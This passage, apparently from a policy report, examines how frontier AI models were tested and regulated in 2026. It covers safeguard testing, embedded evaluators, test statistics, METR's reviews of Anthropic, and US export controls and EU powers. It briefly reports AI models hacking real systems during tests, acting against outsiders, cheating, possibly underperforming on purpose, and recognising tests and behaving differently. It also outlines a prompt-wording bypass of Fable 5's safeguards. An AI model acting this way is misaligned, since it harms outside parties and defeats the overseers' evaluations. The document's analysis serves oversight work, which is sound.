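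Human attackers can miss weaknesses that an automated search finds. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that people had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking one of its defences without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The following month UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Passing a safeguard test therefore shows only that the safeguards withstood the attacks known at the time.

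Testers must also check that the safeguards allow legitimate work. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. That seems like a good trade for the public, but biologists who face the extra refusals every day may disagree.

### Evaluators inside the companies

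Since the autumn of 2026, some private evaluators have had closer access to AI companies than government testers usually get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' inner workings). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

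In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes another review, for which METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public risk report and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material can change a reviewer's conclusions. In October, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

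A government tester who receives a model for 30 days can measure what it does, but may learn little about how the company trains it, uses it internally or responds when staff warn of a problem. Embedded evaluators can observe all of this for months, and can examine models that the company never intends to release. They are therefore much better placed to notice something like the message board that OpenAI's models built during testing.

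Governments can also use classified knowledge of real attackers and weapons, which UK AISI gave in 2024 as one reason for state testing. CAISI can test in classified settings, but an embedded evaluator usually can't. The AI Office can demand access even after a company has changed its mind about granting it, whereas an embedded evaluator depends on an agreement with the company it examines. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies still provide the access and computing it needs.

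The two kinds of testing would complement each other. If METR found that a company's monitoring often missed a certain kind of behaviour, CAISI or UK AISI could spend part of its month testing the next model for that behaviour. For this to work, the embedded evaluators' contracts would have to let them share confidential findings with governments before publication.

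## Judging how much a test result shows

Failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one. If a model takes over a simulated company network, testers know that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, but it's also possible that a tool was broken, the instructions were poor, the money ran out or the model held back. Someone with more patience may later find an ability that the testers missed.

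Successes also need checking, because the model may have looked up the answer. A tester can usually find out by reading one transcript, whereas no number of failed transcripts can prove that the model lacks an ability.

Searches for past incidents have the same weakness. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff found the missing set only while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

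The second search is more convincing partly because of its size and partly because it found the known cases again. Testers can run the same check by including tasks they already know the model can do. If the model fails those, something is wrong with the test.

### What a run of failures still allows

Suppose that a model attempts a dangerous task 60 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes the chance 5%:

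(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The model could therefore still succeed in almost 5% of attempts. Dividing three by the number of failures gives approximately this upper limit. Testers need about 300 failures in a row to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Running that many attempts gets expensive. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated network, so 300 attempts could use 30 billion tokens.

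Low rates matter because an attacker can also try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts will succeed at least once in 100 attempts with a probability of:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

If each attempt to attack a model has a 2% chance of success, all 60 attempts in a test would fail about 30% of the time (0.98^60 ≈ 0.30). Testers could easily report a score of zero for a model that would probably give a persistent attacker what they wanted.

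Whether a 2% success rate is usable depends on the task. A hacker knows at once when an attempt has worked, although the failures may alert the defenders. Someone with 100 different sets of instructions for growing a pathogen, two of them correct, would have to test them in a laboratory to find the right ones. So I would not be equally alarmed by the same low score in both fields.

 

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If all 60 fail because of one faulty tool, or because the model refuses the same request each time, they provide little more evidence than a single failure. Testers can reduce this problem by varying the tasks, tools and instructions.

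Small samples also make success rates uncertain. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's test network in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. The later version succeeded in 6 of 10, for an interval of 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap so much that the counts alone don't prove an improvement. The later version also completed a second test network that the first had failed to complete, which is better evidence of improvement.

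An average across models can also hide a much higher rate in one of them. In UK AISI's July incident, agents acted against outsiders in 8% of runs across all seven models. Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even the 21% figure is a poor estimate of how often customers would see this behavior, because the model ran without its usual safeguards.

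### Where the errors come from

More attempts make a result more precise, but they don't correct a test that is wrong in the same way every time. Most such errors make a model look less capable than it is:

| Source of error | Usual effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Ability looks too low | Better tools, larger budgets and versions that don't refuse |
| Short test period | Ability looks too low | Start on an earlier version, and list the tests that nobody had time to run |
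| Tasks too easy | Nobody can tell how far ability extends | Harder tasks |
| Tasks seen in training | Ability looks too high | New, private tasks |
| Released version differs | Either direction | Repeat some tests on the launch version |
| New tools after release | The old result becomes too low | Test again at set intervals |
| Model recognises the test | Either direction | Compare with behaviour in real use |

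Elicitation is hardest to judge if a model might be underperforming on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that deliberate underperformance was unlikely and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading. Both checks need the developer's cooperation, because testers must see the model's reasoning and be able to trust the developer's answers.

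When testing time is short, evaluators rely more on the developer's own evidence. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary. Relying on Anthropic's information was sensible, since METR could not have run 212 benchmarks itself in that time. But an official should treat the result as an expert reading of the developer's data, with a few independent tests added.

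Testers are running out of hard tasks in AI research as well as in hacking. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

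Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in its February risk report. Its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests, so the argument that they could not automate research depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to about 17% of similar staff could still disagree, according to the formula above.

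Tasks that a model has seen in training cause the opposite error. In HCAST, a METR benchmark, 64 tasks (about 34%) have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. It is unclear how many of them are among the 97 tasks that METR used to measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. A model may not have memorised a published solution, but the possibility makes a high score harder to interpret. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors warned that many people overstate the measure's precision.

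Results also go out of date. Time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, according to the same note. This was largely due to new models, but an existing model can also improve when someone builds better software around it for planning, searching or checking its work. In its June progress report, METR (2026) treats repeated assessments of a whole company as more promising than judging one model at its release. It has good reason to, because a 30-day review before launch can't account for tools that nobody has built yet.

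### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of remarks about being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during training.

These rates count only what a model writes down. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the underlying ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored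 highest in its family.

The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues, who include UK AISI staff, found that the results depended noticeably on which model had written the real-use transcripts, and had to correct for this. They also asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

A model can register the difference between a test and ordinary use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined. The absence of any remark about testing is therefore weak evidence that a model did not recognize the test.

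There is evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Several research groups cited by Li and colleagues altered a model's internal representation of being tested, and its behaviour on safety tests changed. A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has consequences. The second possibility makes the hacking incidents at Anthropic harder to interpret, because Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access.

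Some evaluators have already reduced their reliance on such tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) mainly disagreed with Anthropic because test recognition might have weakened the alignment assessment. An official who receives no assessment for this reason should not treat its absence as a favorable result.

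More realistic tests and access to a model's internal activity make test results more informative. But models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so officials should probably give less weight each year to good behaviour in a test and more to records of what models do in real work.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

All these problems appear in the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In its section on misalignment, the company uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe is low. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would probably contain many of the harms that could still arise. The company acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk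 Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, notes that the company had raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

METR's review followed on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

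This agreement is fragile. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable of serious harm, the next model may not be safe. Testers already have too few tasks hard enough to show what the next model can't do.

Examples withheld from the public version lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its agreement didn't depend much on the monitoring. But someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion by trusting the monitoring too much, and then relied on it for a more capable model.

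Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much deeper access for two documents it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The other was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so outsiders have to trust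 METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

### Structured arguments instead of scores

Anthropic's report resembles a "safety case", which engineers have long used in fields such as nuclear power. A plant's operator sets out a structured argument that the plant is safe, with evidence for each step, and a regulator looks for flaws in it. The proposal for AI is that a developer should have to make such an argument before release, and officials should challenge it instead of just checking whether a score is below a limit.

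The main advantage of listing an argument's claims separately is that everyone can see what the conclusion depends on, and an official can concentrate on the weakest claim. Suppose an argument needs three claims to be true: the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, the released model is the one that testers examined, and the safeguards work. If each claim is 90% likely and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is only 73%.

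Backup safeguards can reduce the chance of total failure. If any one of three safeguards is enough, and each fails 10% of the time, all three fail together in 1 in 1,000 cases, provided their failures are unrelated. Often the failures will be related, and a model that recognises tests could undermine the evidence for several safeguards at once.

A written argument about risk gives reviewers much more to object to than a bare score, and Anthropic has let outsiders challenge its arguments since its first attempt in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from its models was "very low, but not fully negligible", and was published with an internal review and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted material, written answers and interviews with staff.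 METR later found Anthropic's February 2026 argument on automated research inadequate. After a second round of review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report.

The approach also has serious weaknesses. The developer writes the argument, chooses its structure and knows far more than the reader. Terms such as "somewhat unlikely" express judgements that nobody can check as they would a count of successes. A long, careful document can also persuade an official who has only a month to read it, even if the argument is weak.

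Who does the challenging also matters. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Its reviews have been more critical than one would expect from a captured evaluator, but Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. The AI Office has authority that companies cannot revoke, but too few staff, while CAISI lacks both the authority and the money.

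Structured arguments would be a useful addition to test scores but should not replace them, because a developer can always extend an argument to explain away an awkward finding. A result that crosses a limit officials set before the test is harder to explain away, so officials should keep some fixed limits that trigger closer study. They should use their own testing time on the claims they doubt most. The EU is closer to this approach than the United States, because its Code of Practice already requires a report on each model's risks. The AI Office could ask developers to write these reports as arguments and to name the results that would have changed their conclusion.

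### Questions to ask before relying on a result

Before an official relies on a test, whoever ran it, they should be able to answer these questions:

- Which version did the testers examine, and what has the developer changed since?
- How many independent attempts did they make, and how high a success rate do the failures still allow?
- Was the model still improving when the time or money ran out?
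- Were the tasks hard enough to reveal the danger, and could the model have seen them before?
- Did anyone read the transcripts for cheating, refusals and broken tools?
- How often did the model recognise the test, and did it then behave differently?
- How much of the evidence came from the developer, and what could the developer remove or edit?
- Does the conclusion depend on what the model can't do or on safeguards that might fail?
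- When should somebody repeat the test?

A result from another government needs a few more checks. The foreign testers may have looked for different dangers. A good result on the NSA's hacking benchmark, for example, wouldn't show whether a model poses biological risks. The testers may also have tested safeguards that the developer doesn't use in the official's own country, and their secrecy rules may prevent them from explaining a finding. UK AISI often publishes the number of attempts, the computing budget and the average progress, so a foreign official can work out how much a failure shows. If the test is classified and the threshold is secret, an official who learns only that a model fell below the threshold can't do even the first calculation in this section. The official could then ask to see the transcripts in a secure setting or, if that isn't possible, rerun a few comparable tasks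 on the launch version.

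## From test result to release decision

A worrying test result stops a release only if someone with power over the model acts on it, and the testers usually lack that power. CAISI and UK AISI can warn a developer, and the NSA can designate a model as covered, but none of them can keep a model off the market. The developer can, as Anthropic did when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two months later, the US Commerce Department showed that it could also keep a model off the market by using export controls, which restrict giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but there is no public record that it has.

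### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government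 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans lost access too, including security teams that were using Mythos to repair software.

Officials had apparently tried persuasion first. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. The administration complained that Amazon had warned of a way around the safeguards and that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

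Over 80 security specialists, including senior staff at Nvidia and Adobe, urged Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new use of export-control powers that raised questions for the wider AI industry.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June he dropped it for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. This restored access for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The controls on Fable 5 stayed, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the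 requirement, he ended it for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It also promised to assign staff to work beside government evaluators, provide computing power for their tests and warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. When the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to more partners, but it was still coordinating with the government on which other American and foreign partners could have it.

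### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to begin the release with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

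OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a limited preview of the three models in the GPT-5.6 family, of which Sol is the most capable. To choose the partners, OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

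CAISI then tested the models further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted a source saying that the administration had given the "green light". The models went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

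### What the tests had shown

In both cases the government acted on claims that outsiders can only partly check:

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Users could get around Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic confirmed one narrow technique |
| The technique exposed dangerous hacking ability | Anthropic's tests indicate that it did not |
| Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models | The models' known abilities, but no reported case |
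| Anthropic ignored a warning | The administration's account |
| GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos | OpenAI's benchmark scores, which broadly agree |
| GPT-5.6 was ready for the public by 8 July | No published test results from CAISI |

The technique against Fable 5 came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models. They worded their prompts in a way that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

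The company ran these tests itself, and it wanted its product back on the market. But the tests rightly measure how much the bypass added to what an attacker could already do. A bypass that lets people do something they can already do with a weaker model adds little risk. Before the launch, US and British government testers and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

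The government could reasonably reply that a narrow bypass may be the first sign of a wider one. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a universal jailbreak would have given anyone with an account the strongest hacking model then available. That risk would justify a short pause to check for one. It is a weaker explanation for why the order also covered Mythos 5, since the partners who used Mythos already had it with fewer safeguards. Officials seem to have worried about who had the models as much as about the bypass. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, for an approved list of users, which fits this reading.

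It is also unclear whether the government's own testers were alarmed. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI changed its view after 12 June, or if Commerce officials weighed the same findings differently. CAISI has not published the findings needed to tell which explanation is right.

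The case for caution was somewhat stronger for GPT-5.6. On ExploitBench, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. However, it did not reach the level OpenAI calls "critical". In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to run automated attacks against its own safeguards.

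The public cannot tell whether the extra two weeks made the models safer. Altman's "many changes" may have fixed a serious weakness or only adjusted some filters. A review focused on outsiders misusing the model could also miss what the model might do on its own. Twelve days after the public launch, OpenAI disclosed that Sol had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that make chips or chip-making equipment and deal with China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the method is not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

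The letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers items that military intelligence services might obtain. Lutnick named the Chinese and Russian services as a concern, according to Reuters' account of the letter in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

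Mayer Brown identifies several weaknesses in this argument. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, whereas the order applied to foreign persons from every country.

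The government's best defense of the order is the risk the models pose. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to the finding about foreign intelligence services. An order limited to a few countries would also have been hard to enforce against people who can hide their location.

No judge has decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports. Legion dropped the case once its access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual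 statute for challenging federal agencies, so any future plaintiff will have to show that officials went beyond the Act altogether or violated the Constitution.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Think tanks on both the left and the right concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of OpenAI's preview, makes the practical objection that nobody knows what a developer must do to get approval. Companies could comply with a strict rule if it were written down, but even the administration has not worked out what would make it comfortable with a model at the level of Mythos.

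Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president now effectively decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, without a law from Congress. In the article's example, the president could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. The article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

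The White House denies that companies need government permission to release their models. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release them. According to the White House, testing and meetings with government experts are voluntary, and the June order rules out licensing.

The order's disclaimer of licensing covers only its own section on frontier models, so it supports the White House less than the official suggested. Lutnick's letter therefore did not violate the order, but the order also does not show that the United States has no licensing. Commerce can require licences under a different law, and it did so with Anthropic. For 18 days the company needed a federal licence, in the ordinary legal sense, before it could give its product to a large part of the world's population.

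GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. Nobody has reported a letter or a legal threat to OpenAI, and the company called its decision a short-term step towards wider release. But it made that decision two weeks after a competitor lost its best models overnight. According to S&P Global, Kessler was later asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the order's pathway, and that the industry was now aware of this. Because the official in charge of enforcement has described a penalty for declining, the scheme is not voluntary in any useful sense.

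Large developers may still like the arrangement more than the word "licensing" suggests. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without a statute, and courts would have quickly blocked one. A voluntary scheme avoids that problem, and leading companies gain from it because they help write the rules and choose the trusted partners. The order also sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners, so in principle it might never reach the public. OpenAI's complaints about the preview suggest that the benefits are limited, at least for a company with a finished product to sell.

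Two cases are also weak evidence of a system. Both occurred within a single month, before the framework existed, and Altman expected the next release to go more smoothly. If officials have since applied known criteria within 30 days, "licensing" would be too strong a word for what they do now. The framework's text would help show whether they have, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

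### The First Amendment

A permit system might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. US courts are most suspicious of "prior restraint", an order that stops speech before anyone has heard it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government warned of harm to national security.

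This protects a developer only if releasing a model counts as speech, which the courts have not settled. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the US government also restricted through export controls in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that code also performs functions, which judges should consider when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

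A company that publishes its weights resembles those programmers more than a company that sells access to a model on its own servers does. The comparison is still imperfect, because people can read source code but learn very little from billions of numbers. An order against a service such as Fable 5 would therefore probably survive a free-speech challenge more easily than the same order against an open-weight release. This is a problem for regulators because nobody can undo an open-weight release.

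A court can find a restriction unconstitutional even if the government calls it voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices that listed titles it found objectionable, thanked them for their cooperation and mentioned possible prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court held the practice unconstitutional because of the notices' effect. A developer could compare the request about GPT-5.6 to those notices, especially after Kessler's remark. But it would have to be willing to sue the government that reviews its next model, and it would have to persuade a judge that a model is speech.

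Courts have also required permit systems for speech to have clear standards and quick review by a judge. The June arrangements had neither. Congress could provide both by statute, which would give the power to stop a release a much stronger legal basis than letters and requests do.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has discussed such a law but has not passed one. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The next day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. By 29 September the bipartisan talks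 had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord with six companies that day.

Two other senators tried to pass bills by "unanimous consent", which avoids a recorded vote but lets a single objection stop the bill. John Kennedy, a Republican, failed with the AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). At the end of September, a Republican objection blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. Two of Warner's less contentious bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed. Belmore (2026),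 in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that he would keep pressing for the review bill. Neither AI bill got a vote, so these failures are little evidence of how many senators support them.

Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

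The government would have found it very difficult to get the June order if it had needed to go to court first. On the public evidence, a narrow bypass that weaker models could match falls far short of an imminent catastrophe, so Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. A court requirement is plainly in Anthropic's interest, and it fits the company's 12 June statement, which supported a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. But such a high standard is a problem because tests rarely prove imminent danger. They show that a model can do something harmful, and officials must then estimate how soon someone will use it that way. A lower standard for a short pause and a higher one for a long ban would suit this evidence better.

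None of these proposals has become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU already has the kind of statute that the American bills would create. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", make three kinds of request to the developer of a general-purpose model:

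- It can ask for steps to comply with the basic duties that apply to all such models, for example on documentation.
- It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.
- It can ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these "requests", but they are orders in practice because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Act requires an official evaluation only before the second kind, such as a request for a better filter. Read literally, it would let the Commission order the withdrawal of a model that the Commission has not tested. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

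The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Washington's June settlement with Anthropic would fit this procedure quite well, but in Europe the promises would be part of a legal decision, and breaking them would have consequences. If Anthropic broke its promises to Washington, Lutnick could presumably write another letter, but nobody has explained what would follow.

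Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, refused to provide information or access to a model, or ignored an Article 93 request. The maximum fine is €15 million only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond.

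A developer can challenge any of these decisions in the EU's courts. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Challenging a withdrawal order does not automatically suspend it, so the model would stay off the market unless a judge granted interim relief. Before the Commission takes a restrictive measure, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to comment, but it can skip this step in an emergency.

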